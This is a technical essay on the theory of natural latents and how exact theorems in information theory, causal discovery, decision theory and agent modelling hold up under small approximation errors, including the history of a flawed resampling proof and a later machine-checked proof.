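A more basic problem is that KL divergence is not a distance, because it violates the triangle inequality. For three coins that land heads with probability 0.01, 0.0001 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the divergence is 0.05 bits from the first to the second and 0.03 bits from the second to the third, but 3.2 bits from the first to the third. Small errors are therefore sure to add up to a small total only in proofs that stick to rules like the ones above, and one can't simply replace a distribution with another that is close to it.

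### Translating one agent's concepts into another's

The main use of the bound is to compare two agents, Alice and Bob. They assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, but each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a different latent variable that mediates between them. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent Bob uses.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" direction is the central bound, with Bob's latent as the mediator Λ and Alice's as Λ′. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about X₁ from X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, and together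 these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The approximate version is only slightly weaker than the exact one. For Alice to have at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about her latent given any exact mediator Bob might use, her redundancy error must be at most 0.1 bits, and an error of 0.05 bits is enough. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other to within ε + 2δ.

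Bob's latent can still contain far more than Alice's. Two distant chunks of a gas are nearly independent given its temperature and pressure, and either chunk is enough to measure the temperature and pressure. Bob might track these two quantities and an unrelated die roll, while Alice's concept is only whether the gas is above 50°C. Alice's concept is redundant, so it is a function of Bob's. Bob's is not a function of Alice's, because Alice's concept doesn't mediate.

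Wentworth and Lorell hope that results like this will help people and AI systems find words for the same things. They also suggest using such results in science. If a physicist's concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains how those parts interact must contain enough information to recover the concept.

The bound on H(Λ′ | Λ) limits how much information about Λ′ is missing from Λ, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can compute Λ′ from Λ. Lang, Jenner and Chan had raised this objection to the earlier theorems, which also didn't account for computational difficulty, and Wentworth agreed that this was a gap. For example, a cryptographic one-way function can scramble a message so that only one original is possible, which makes the conditional entropy of the original given the scrambled message zero. The translation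 is still useless if nobody can find the original in practice.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Lang, Jenner and Chan gave the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position reveals the side, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the separation between the particles, and then only the center of mass reveals the side. Wentworth answered that physics is local, which strongly favors dividing the world into separate regions of space. That seems reasonable for particles and gases, but it is less obvious how to apply it to other systems, such as the internal variables of a neural network.

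### Why the exact version is nearly empty

With ε and δ both zero, the theorems are still true, but they apply to almost nothing. Exact redundancy means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability one.

Suppose every combination of values of X₁ and X₂ has positive probability. Then f₁(x₁) must equal f₂(x₂) for every pair of values, so both functions are constant. Λ is therefore constant, and a constant mediates between X₁ and X₂ only if they are independent. Wentworth and Lorell also conclude that if no probability is zero, a natural latent exists only when the variables are independent, and it is then trivial.

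For this reason, the dice from the box have no exact natural latent. A fair die could land on six 1,000 times in a row and then not once in the next 1,000 rolls. This will never happen in practice, but its probability isn't zero.

Even a tiny amount of noise can rule out an exact natural latent. If X₂ is a perfect copy of a fair bit X₁, the bit is an exact natural latent. But if the copying fails once in a million times, no exact natural latent exists, so an exact theorem doesn't apply. The theorem with an error term still does, and its conclusion is only slightly weaker. If Λ is X₁, it mediates perfectly and its redundancy error is about 0.00002 bits, so the uncertainty about Λ given any exact mediator is at most about 0.00004 bits.

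### The case for error terms

In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell write, "Crucially for practical application, our theorems are robust to approximation error". They later explain that "the cases where interesting natural latents do exist usually involve approximate natural latents". In the gas, a typical case, two chunks give almost the same estimate of the temperature and are almost independent given the temperature, so neither condition holds exactly.

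Natural latents need error terms because they have very few exact examples, even in theory. This is a stronger argument than the usual one that real data are noisy. Garrabrant's theory, by contrast, has plenty of exact examples, since he can stipulate a factored set. A theory of natural latents without error terms would leave out gases, dice and nearly everything else it was meant to explain.

Error terms also make the theorem easier to combine with other results. The bound on the translation error shrinks in proportion to ε and δ, so any result on how fast a learner's errors shrink also gives a rate for the translation error.

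The guarantee weakens as the errors grow, and the errors should be small compared with the mutual information between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell say that two single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent to a good approximation. Yet if every bias is equally likely, a constant latent is perfectly redundant and mediates to within 0.08 bits, not much more than the 0.058 bits in Carol's example. It should not count as a good approximation because 0.08 bits is all the information the two flips share.

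The die example meets this standard less easily if the bias can take any value, rather than the two values in the box. Suppose the chance of a six can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and we record only whether each roll is a six. Two batches of 1,000 rolls then share about 3.9 bits of information. The exact chance of a six mediates perfectly between the batches, but no finite batch determines it, so it has to be rounded. The 2024 post accordingly refers to the bias "to reasonable precision".

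| Rounding of the chance of a six | Mediation error ε | Redundancy error δ |
|---|---|---|
| None: a single band from 0 to 1 | 3.9 bits | 0 |
| Ten equal bands | about 1 bit | 0.3 bits |
| A hundred equal bands | close to 0 | 2.3 bits |

Rounding the bias into wide bands leaves the batches with a lot of detail in common, while narrow bands are hard to identify from one batch. More rolls don't solve this, because they make any given band easier to identify but also reveal more shared detail within it. Under the weaker redundancy condition of 2023, rounding is unnecessary, but the error is still about half a bit however long the batches are, because a second batch of equal size always halves the variance of the estimate. So a die with a few distinct possible biases has an excellent natural latent, but a die whose bias could lie anywhere in a continuous range has only a rough one.

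One condition in the translation theorem, that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, has no error term. Two agents who learned from different finite samples will almost never meet it. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) examines whether this is a weakness and concludes that it is.

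## When an exact theorem survives small errors and when it fails

A theorem can depend completely on harmless-looking exact assumptions, such as "Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities" or "no probability is zero". The second assumption appears in a standard rule about conditional independence, and that rule fails about as badly as possible when its other conditions hold only approximately.

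### Three nearly identical bits

Suppose X is independent of Y once Z is known, and independent of Z once Y is known. Suppose also that every combination of values has a positive probability. Then X is independent of Y and Z together. This is called the intersection axiom. The first condition means that the probability of X given both Y and Z doesn't depend on the value of Y, and the second means that it doesn't depend on the value of Z. Since every combination can occur, we can get from any pair of values of Y and Z to any other by changing one value at a time, without changing the probability of X.

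Let X, Y and Z be copies of one fair bit, each flipped independently with probability 0.001, so that all eight combinations are possible. X and Y share only about 0.0074 bits of information given Z, and X and Z share the same amount given Y, so both conditions nearly hold. But X shares 0.987 of a possible 1 bit with Y and Z together.

Making the errors in the conditions smaller makes the error in the conclusion larger. With a flip chance of one in a million, each condition fails by about 0.000017 bits and the conclusion fails by 0.99998 bits. So no bound f(ε) on the conclusion's error can shrink to zero along with ε.

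The proof fails at the step that changes one value at a time. To get from Y = Z = 0 to Y = Z = 1, it has to pass through a case where Y and Z differ. There, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, although knowing only that Y is 0 makes it 99.8% likely that X is 0. The conditions fail badly in these cases, but this adds little to the mutual information, which is an average over all cases, because Y and Z differ only 0.2% of the time.

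With a flip chance of zero, the three bits are perfect copies. They meet both independence conditions exactly but violate the conclusion, and the axiom excludes them only because some combinations have probability zero. The noisy copies are therefore very close to a counterexample. If every combination has probability at least some fixed c above zero, the distribution cannot come arbitrarily close to this counterexample, and an error bound exists. The bound gets worse as c shrinks, so we cannot calculate it from knowing only that no probability is zero.

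### Which implications relax

Kenig (2025), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, studies this problem in general. Conditional mutual information measures, in bits, how far each independence condition fails. An implication relaxes by a factor λ if, in every distribution, the conclusion fails by at most λ times the total failure of the conditions, so the error bound is linear.

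Some implications relax with no loss at all. If A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of C. The approximate version is

I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B) + I(A; C | B),

which follows from the chain rule for mutual information, so λ = 1.

Kenig proved that the same factor holds for every independence that can be read off a directed graph. A Bayes net with n variables is built from n conditions, one per variable, each stating that the variable is independent of the earlier ones given its parents. The d-separation procedure finds all the other independences that follow from these conditions. With 20 variables, if each condition fails by at most 0.001 bits, then each of the other independences fails by at most 0.02 bits.

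Undirected graphs have no such guarantee. In these graphs, a missing edge means that two variables are independent given all the others. Concluding that whole groups of variables are independent requires the intersection axiom, and Kenig proved that this axiom doesn't relax by any finite factor, even if every probability is positive. (The distribution in the proof is larger, but it is built around a noisy triple like the one above.) If a program builds an undirected graph from data and ignores any dependence below 0.01 bits, it removes all three edges between the noisy copies, because each pair shares only 0.0074 bits given the third. The resulting graph wrongly implies that three almost identical bits are independent.

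*Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) shows that an implication always relaxes if it can be proved using only Shannon's basic inequalities, which state that entropy never falls when variables are added and that mutual information is never negative. However, the guaranteed factor is (2ⁿ)! for n variables, which is already about 2 × 10¹³ for four. The largest factor Kenig and Suciu could show to be necessary is 3, so the factor actually needed may be much smaller.

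Some valid implications have no proof of this kind. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, call an inequality essentially conditional if it holds whenever certain quantities are exactly zero, but no multiple of those quantities can compensate when they are not. Kenig and Suciu adapted one of their examples into an implication with four conditions:

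- C and D are independent given A.
- C and D are independent given B.
- A and B are independent.
- B and C are independent given D.

Together these imply that C and D are independent. To test the approximate version, let (A, B, C, D) be 0000 or 0101 with probability 1/2 − t each, and 1010 or 1100 with probability t each. The first three conditions hold exactly. The fourth fails by about 2.9t² bits, while the conclusion fails by about t bits. The conclusion's error is 34 times the fourth condition's at t = 0.01 and about 350 times at t = 0.001. This ratio grows without limit as t approaches 0, so no fixed λ guarantees that the conclusion's error is at most λ times the condition's.

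This is a much milder failure than that of the noisy copies. Kenig and Suciu use an infinite family of inequalities, due to František Matúš, from which an error term follows. If each condition fails by at most ε bits and the variables are single bits, then for every whole number k

I(C; D) ≤ (k + 3)ε + 1/k.

With k near 1/√ε, this is roughly 2√ε, or 0.02 bits when ε is 0.0001. Kenig and Suciu proved that a similar bound exists whenever the implication also holds for limits of entropies. The conclusion's error is then at most λ times the conditions' errors plus an arbitrarily small share of the total entropy, though λ may have to grow as that share shrinks.

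The requirement about limits matters. Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung proved in 1997 that if A and B are independent, both unconditionally and given C, then the information C and D share is at most the sum of what they share given A and what they share given B. Kaced and Romashchenko showed that this holds for every distribution but not for every limit, so some distributions come arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions yet miss the conclusion by a fixed amount. This requires variables with more and more possible values, because with a fixed number of values the limit would itself be a distribution.

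### The same problem in causal discovery

Statisticians faced this problem long before alignment theorists did. Programs that infer causes from observational data usually rely on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. The usual justification, as for Garrabrant's general position, is that exact coincidences have probability zero.

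A three-variable graph in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) shows what can go wrong. X₁ affects X₂, and both affect X₃. Suppose a one-unit increase in X₁ raises X₂ by 0.5 and directly lowers X₃ by 0.24, while a one-unit increase in X₂ raises X₃ by 0.5. Each variable has independent noise with variance 1. The indirect effect of X₁ on X₃ through X₂ is 0.25, so the total effect is 0.01 and the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is about 0.009. An analyst needs roughly 98,000 observations for an 80% chance of detecting this correlation.

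With a few thousand observations, the PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, will usually treat X₁ and X₃ as independent and remove the arrow between them. Since both are still related to X₂, it concludes that X₁ and X₃ are separate causes of X₂. This reverses the arrow from X₂ to X₃, even though that effect is large and easy to detect. Faithfulness doesn't prevent this error, because it excludes a direct effect of exactly −0.25 but allows −0.24.

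James Robins and three colleagues proved in 2003 that this difficulty is general. Under faithfulness, methods such as the PC algorithm are pointwise consistent, meaning that for any one distribution the chance of error goes to zero as the data grow. But they are not uniformly consistent, since no sample size is large enough for all distributions. When the order of the variables is unknown, every distribution has others arbitrarily close to it with a substantially different causal effect, so no test can reliably tell such distributions apart with a fixed amount of data.

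In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012, first presented in 2003), Zhang and Spirtes proposed a stronger assumption. Under λ-strong faithfulness, whenever the graph doesn't imply that two variables are independent given some set of others, their correlation given that set must be larger than λ in absolute value. This rules out near-cancellations, and one sample size works for every allowed distribution. They also considered a weaker assumption, that a small correlation implies a small direct effect, which is easier to believe but means the program must sometimes return "no conclusion".

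Uhler and colleagues drew random graphs, chose each effect uniformly between −1 and 1, and measured how often strong faithfulness failed. With ten variables and an average of two neighbors each, it failed in nearly all cases for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes almost eight million observations, so even very large samples would leave most of these graphs in doubt.

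They also proved lower bounds on the failure rate for particular graph shapes. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, the bounds are about 9% for a tree, 37% for a single loop and more than 99.99% for a graph with eight parallel paths from one cause to one effect. Each additional path gives effects another chance to cancel. Excluding weak effects helped considerably with trees but barely helped with parallel paths, where strong effects cancel just as easily.

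A rate of 70% makes it hard to treat near-coincidences as rare, although the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice and real effects may be distributed more favorably. Uhler and colleagues also note that the problem disappears if the order of the variables is known in advance, because one then only has to test whether each effect is zero. But factored sets are supposed to supply that order, so it can't be assumed in advance.

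### What this means for factored sets

The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets is an equivalence, and its two directions behave very differently under small errors.

The inference from structure to independence still holds approximately when the factors are only approximately independent. Let P be the true distribution, and let Q be the distribution in which each factor keeps its marginal distribution but all factors are independent. If the KL divergence from P to Q is at most ε bits, then any two questions X and Y that are orthogonal given Z have at most ε bits of mutual information given Z.

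This follows from the exact theorem. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) equals the KL divergence from the true distribution of X, Y and Z to the nearest one in which X and Y are independent given Z. By the fundamental theorem, X and Y are independent given Z under Q. The divergence from P to Q is at most ε over whole worlds, and restricting both distributions to X, Y and Z can't increase it. So this half of the theorem has an error term after all, with f(ε) = ε. A theorist who stipulates a factored set can therefore tolerate slightly dependent factors.

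Inferring structure from independence is fragile, because the analyst sees only one distribution. In the two-bit example, X was the device's input, and the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 had probabilities 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. The independence of X and Z ("do the bits differ?") showed that X came first. A different device could take Y as its input, with Y equal to 0 in 82% of cases. When Y is 0, the output X is 1 in 81 of 82 cases. When Y is 1, X is 0 in 55% of cases. This device produces the same four pairs with probabilities 1%, 9.9%, 81% and 8.1%.

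X and Z are no longer independent, but the dependence is so weak that an analyst would need almost ten million observations for an 80% chance of detecting it. With one million observations, the analyst will usually treat X and Z as orthogonal and infer that X comes before Y, which is backwards. Small errors can therefore lead to a wrong answer as well as to no answer. General position excludes the value that would make X and Z exactly independent (50% instead of 55%), but not the values nearby.

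An assumption like strong faithfulness would fix this too. It would require questions that are not orthogonal to share at least some minimum amount of information. This would probably be even harder to satisfy than strong faithfulness is in Pearl's setting. Uhler and colleagues found that failures become more common as the number of variables grows, and Garrabrant counts every partition of the set of worlds as a variable, so just eight worlds give 4,140 variables.

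### Decision axioms that nearly hold

Other exact theorems still hold approximately when their assumptions are slightly violated. In decision theory, a standard result is that anyone whose choices between lotteries satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the prizes. Real people violate the axioms, but Chambers and Echenique (2025) prove in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* that if the violations are small, some expected utility function still approximately describes the person's choices.

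The relaxed axiom measures violations by comparing every lottery with a gamble between the best and the worst prize. Suppose someone considers lottery p as good as a 60% chance of the best prize, and lottery q as good as a 20% chance. Under the exact axiom, a fair coin toss between p and q should be as good as a 40% chance. The relaxed axiom allows this value to differ from 40% by less than ε, and the same limit applies to every other mixture.

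Let u(p) be the chance of the best prize that makes the simple gamble as good as p, so that u represents the person's actual preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ℓ(p) be the expected utility of p, the probability-weighted average of u over its prizes. Chambers and Echenique prove that u and ℓ differ by less than (m − 1)ε for a lottery with m possible prizes. This is because mixing in one prize at a time builds the lottery in m − 1 steps, and each step adds an error of less than ε. With ε = 0.02, the gap is below 0.02 for two prizes and below 0.04 for three.

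Chambers and Echenique illustrate the size of ε with a version of the Allais paradox. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is a one-in-four chance of playing the first, so no expected utility maximizer would switch. Using a published model of how people distort probabilities, Chambers and Echenique calculate that raising the 25% to 27% would be enough to reverse the second preference. The choices therefore contradict the exact axiom, but the violation is only about 0.02. This figure applies only to these choices, not to the model's behavior in general.

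How a theorist relaxes an axiom also matters. Under the more familiar independence axiom, two equally good lotteries should remain equally good when each is mixed with the same third lottery. When Chambers and Echenique relax this axiom by ε, their bound is ε times the square of the number of prizes. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.18 for three prizes and exceeds 1, the whole length of the scale, for eight or more.

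### Agents that must contain a model of their world

Some theorems about agents also survive small errors. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent with low regret across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. This result avoids the failures seen in causal discovery because an agent that adapts to many changes provides information about many distributions, whereas an analyst with observational data has only one.

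Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result with an explicit formula. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and the rules don't change over time. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By observing only which actions the agent chooses for different goals, one can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

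√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. If the agent is less reliable, with δ = 0.5, the bound rises only to 0.1. For a perfect agent, with δ = 0, the bound is still 0.071, because most of the error comes from the limited length of the goals. If n increases to 1,001 with δ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.024. The formula therefore combines a convergence rate in n with an error term in δ.

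The agent's mistakes do little damage because of how P is extracted. To estimate how often an action leads to state s′, we offer the agent a choice between two goals that both involve trying the action 100 times. In one, s′ must follow at most k times, and in the other, more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these goals. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k is around 30. The value of k at which it switches, divided by 100, is an estimate of P.

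An agent with δ = 0.1 can choose the less likely goal only if it is at least 90% as likely as the other, so the split can be no more uneven than about 47% to 53%. The agent can therefore make a wrong choice only very close to the switching point, because farther away the loss would be larger than δ allows.

The formula is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be generally competent and know almost nothing about an event that happens once in a thousand tries, even if that event would be a disaster. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any model. Such an agent can be optimal even if P cannot be inferred from its choices.

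The theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomize, δ has to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two goals always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success. Its choice carries no information about P. For δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the new bound is 0.079 with 100 tries of the action, which requires goals of 201 steps.

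Requiring a low failure rate for every goal is still demanding. Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't meet this requirement, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The models they extracted were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as the theorem's bound, as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

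## One theorem about natural latents, from the exact case to the approximate one

Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent Λ "deterministic" if it meets the strict redundancy condition, and "stochastic" if it meets only the looser one of 2023, which allows noise. Both kinds have to mediate between X₁ and X₂. The looser redundancy condition is

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε,

so someone who knows one observable learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other.

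The translation theorem requires deterministic latents, but stochastic ones are easier to find in data. The three conditions for a stochastic latent Λ amount to each of X₁, X₂ and Λ mediating between the other two, which a researcher can test for any three measured variables. It would therefore help to know that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors that aren't much larger.

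If all the errors are zero, the proof takes a few lines. A proof of the approximate version came sixteen months after Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for it, and they published a false proof during that time.

### The exact case

Suppose X₁ and X₂ each take values from 1 to 4, with these probabilities:

| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
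| X₁ = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The possible pairs form two blocks. Either observable reveals the block, and within a block the observables are independent, so the block label is an exact deterministic natural latent. Attaching the result of an unrelated coin toss to the label gives a stochastic natural latent, which still meets the looser conditions exactly, although neither observable reveals the toss.

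The theorem says that every exact stochastic natural latent has a block label hidden inside it.

1. Take any pair (x₁, x₂) that can occur. By the two redundancy conditions, the probabilities of Λ given x₁ alone, given x₂ alone and given both are all the same.
2. Link each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it. Following a link never changes the probabilities of Λ, so they are constant within each connected block. Either observable determines the block.
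3. Given Λ, the observables are independent, yet both determine the block. Independent variables can be certain to agree only on a constant, so Λ must determine the block as well.
4. Within a block, Λ carries no information about the observables, by step 2. They are independent given Λ, so they are also independent given the block label alone.

The block label is therefore a deterministic natural latent with no error.

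Step 2 depends only on which pairs are possible, however rare they are. The proof of the intersection axiom had the same weakness. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects the block label to a quantity Gács and Körner defined in 1973. This quantity is the most information that two people can each extract from their own observation and be certain to agree on. For two copies of a fair bit, it is 1 bit. A 1% chance of noise makes every pair possible and merges the blocks, so the extractable information drops to zero, although the mutual information only falls to 0.955 bits.

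That breaks the exact proof but doesn't refute the approximate theorem, because X₁ itself is still a good deterministic latent, as it was for the copy that fails one time in a million. An approximate proof has to find such a latent without using blocks.

### The proof of August 2025

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, and said that a bound of 2ε or 3ε would be enough. They spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. In August they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), with a bound of 9ε.

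1. Discard Λ and draw a new latent Λ′ from the probabilities of Λ given X₂ alone. Once X₂ is known, X₁ carries no further information about Λ′, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The other redundancy error was supposed to stay below 9ε, and so was the mediation error, because the looser conditions treat X₁, X₂ and Λ symmetrically.
2. Among the latents that meet this redundancy condition exactly, choose one where neither of the other two errors can fall without the other rising. Calculus shows that if two values of such a latent can occur with the same data, they lead to the same predictions, so merging them costs nothing.
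3. After all the mergers, X₂ determines the latent exactly and X₁ nearly does.

Wentworth and Lorell expected to build almost all their later work on this result. They also rewrote their translation paper to use deterministic latents. The previous year's version used stochastic latents, and nearly every theorem in it had to assume that the two agents' latents interact only through the environment.

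The 9ε bound in step 1 came from a separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an example in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples in their own numerical searches and attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood also suspected rounding errors at first, and one of them spent a day looking for a bug before exact symbolic arithmetic confirmed the result.

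The translation paper's central bound still held, since it applies to deterministic latents wherever they come from. But Wentworth and Lorell could no longer claim that the paper covered stochastic latents as well, and they added a note about the flaw. For a while they thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

### Why the second-order approximation fails

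The resampling proof avoided KL divergence by turning it into ordinary distance. It first replaced Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a small probability z and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error in the theorem by z, so a bound that holds for very small errors must hold for all errors.

When two distributions are close enough, KL divergence (in natural units) is approximately

2 Σ (√P − √Q)²,

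where the sum runs over the outcomes. This is twice a squared distance, and distances obey the triangle inequality. The proof connected the resampled latent to its target in three steps, each with a squared distance of at most the original error. Three steps of length √ε have a total length of at most 3√ε, and squaring that gives 9ε.

The approximation requires P/Q to be close to 1 for each outcome, and the shrinking trick doesn't ensure this. If an outcome has probability p under one distribution and q under the other, the trick turns these into zp and zq, which are both tiny but have the same ratio as before. Suppose two distributions differ only in how often a very rare outcome occurs. If that outcome is 100 times as likely under P, the true KL divergence from P to Q is 2.2 times the approximation. If it is a million times as likely, the factor is 6.4. The factor grows without limit as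 the ratio grows, however small z is.

The theorem itself fails for a related reason, as a small example shows. X₁ is a fair bit, and X₂ is a copy of it that is always correct when X₁ is 1 but wrong with probability one in a million when X₁ is 0. Λ is an alarm that goes off with probability one in a thousand when X₁ is 1 and never when X₁ is 0.

Both redundancy errors are tiny here, because X₂ adds no information about the alarm once X₁ is known, and X₁ adds only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits once X₂ is known.

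Suppose we now resample the alarm from X₂. The new alarm goes off one time in a thousand when X₂ is 1, including the rare cases where X₁ is 0 and the copying has failed. The chance of an alarm is one in a billion given only that X₁ is 0, but one in a thousand given also that X₂ is 1. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, and the new redundancy error is about 10⁻⁸ bits, 13.8 times the original.

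If the copying fails once in a trillion times instead, the factor is 27.6. It grows as the natural logarithm of the ratio, so no constant will do. (The theorem also assumed that every combination has positive probability, but small enough probabilities in place of the zeros make no real difference.)

Gillen and Harwood also found a family of examples in which the factor goes to infinity. This didn't refute the main theorem about deterministic latents. The alarm, for instance, is a very poor mediator, because it carries almost no information about the two bits, which share nearly 1 bit of information. When they took the mediation error into account, they found one example where the factor was still 9.77, but this only ruled out the resampling step with its constant of 9. In a week of searching, they found no case where the best deterministic latent had more than twice the error of the best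 stochastic one.

### The same step with a different measure of error

On 31 October 2025 Lorell proved that resampling does work if Jensen-Shannon divergence replaces KL divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the mean of the KL divergences from each of them to their average. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the distributions and shows you a single sample from it, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the number of bits you learn, on average, about which one they chose.

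It can therefore never exceed 1 bit. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, so the three-step argument works without an approximation. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors for X₁ and X₂, now measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. If we resample Λ from X₁, the error for X₁ becomes zero and the error for X₂ is at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

The mediation error has a bound of the same form, which is again 9ε when the original errors all equal ε. Lorell also states the simpler bound that no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the three original errors.

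In the alarm example, resampling from X₂ now only doubles the error, from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, and the factor stays near 2 however rarely the copying fails. A ratio of a million to one increases the error only slightly more than a ratio of a hundred to one does.

Whether resampling is robust therefore depends on how we measure the error. Changing the measure would mean redoing the error tracking for Bayes nets, which relies on the chain rule for KL divergence, and step 2 of the August proof, which takes derivatives of KL errors. Lorell was unsure whether to switch the whole theory to the new measure and wanted a better justification for whichever one they used.

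Part of the resampling idea also works with KL divergence. In the discussion of the flaw, Wentworth and Lorell proved that when both redundancy conditions are forced on a distribution, one after the other, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the result is at most the sum of the divergences from forcing each condition separately. This divergence is an average over the original distribution, so the bound is consistent with the counterexamples. In the alarm example, the original alarm never goes off after a copying failure, so the average doesn't include the million-to-one ratio.

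### How small can the errors be?

While the general theorem was still open, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) worked out how small the errors of a stochastic latent can be in one family of cases. It starts from an identity that holds for any distribution:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error. The right side is the information Λ carries about the observables, minus the information they share, plus the mediation error. If Λ mediates perfectly, every bit it carries about the observables beyond what they share therefore adds to the total redundancy error.

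Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two measurements that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. The best exact mediator then has a redundancy error of

½ log₂(1 + ρ)

bits for each measurement. This is 0.463 bits at ρ = 0.9 and 0.496 at ρ = 0.99, and it approaches half a bit as the measurements become more alike. At ρ = 1 exactly, the measurements are identical and the error is zero. If some mediation error is acceptable, the best balance for nearly identical measurements is about 0.2 bits for each of the three errors. The exact case is thus not the limit of the nearly exact cases, which helps explain why the exact proof was such a poor guide to the approximate one.

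The approximate theorem can still be true, because noise also raises the error of the stochastic latent. For example, suppose X₂ is a copy of a fair bit X₁ with a 10% chance of error. The best deterministic latent is X₁, with a total error of 0.469 bits. A stochastic latent can do better, using a 1975 construction of Wyner's in which X₁ and X₂ are each a copy of a hidden fair bit with a 5.3% chance of error. The hidden bit mediates perfectly and carries 0.873 bits of information about the pair, while X₁ and X₂ share 0.531 bits. By the identity, its total error is the difference, 0.342 bits. The constant in the theorem must therefore be at least 0.469/0.342, or about 1.37.

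*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* reports that its methods settle the prize question only for Gaussian distributions and don't work for distributions that almost split into blocks.

### A proof checked by machine

On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof of the general theorem in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Lorell had spent about a month trying ways to get language models to write such proofs.

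The theorem says that there is a constant C such that, for any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, some function f of the pair satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | f) + H(f | X₁) + H(f | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

for every latent Λ. C doesn't depend on the distribution or on the number of values.

A Lean proof can still mislead people if the formal statement differs from the intended one, and language models sometimes add assumptions that make a proof easier. Another researcher had already stated the same conjecture in Lean without AI. Lorell's proof also established that version, with a little extra code to connect the two.

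Lorell's first value for C was 1771. Anthropic's model Fable helped reduce it to 698, and a later proof brought it down to 96, the lowest value so far. Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.84, but a later result showed that it is at least 1.948. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did most of the work on an extension to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

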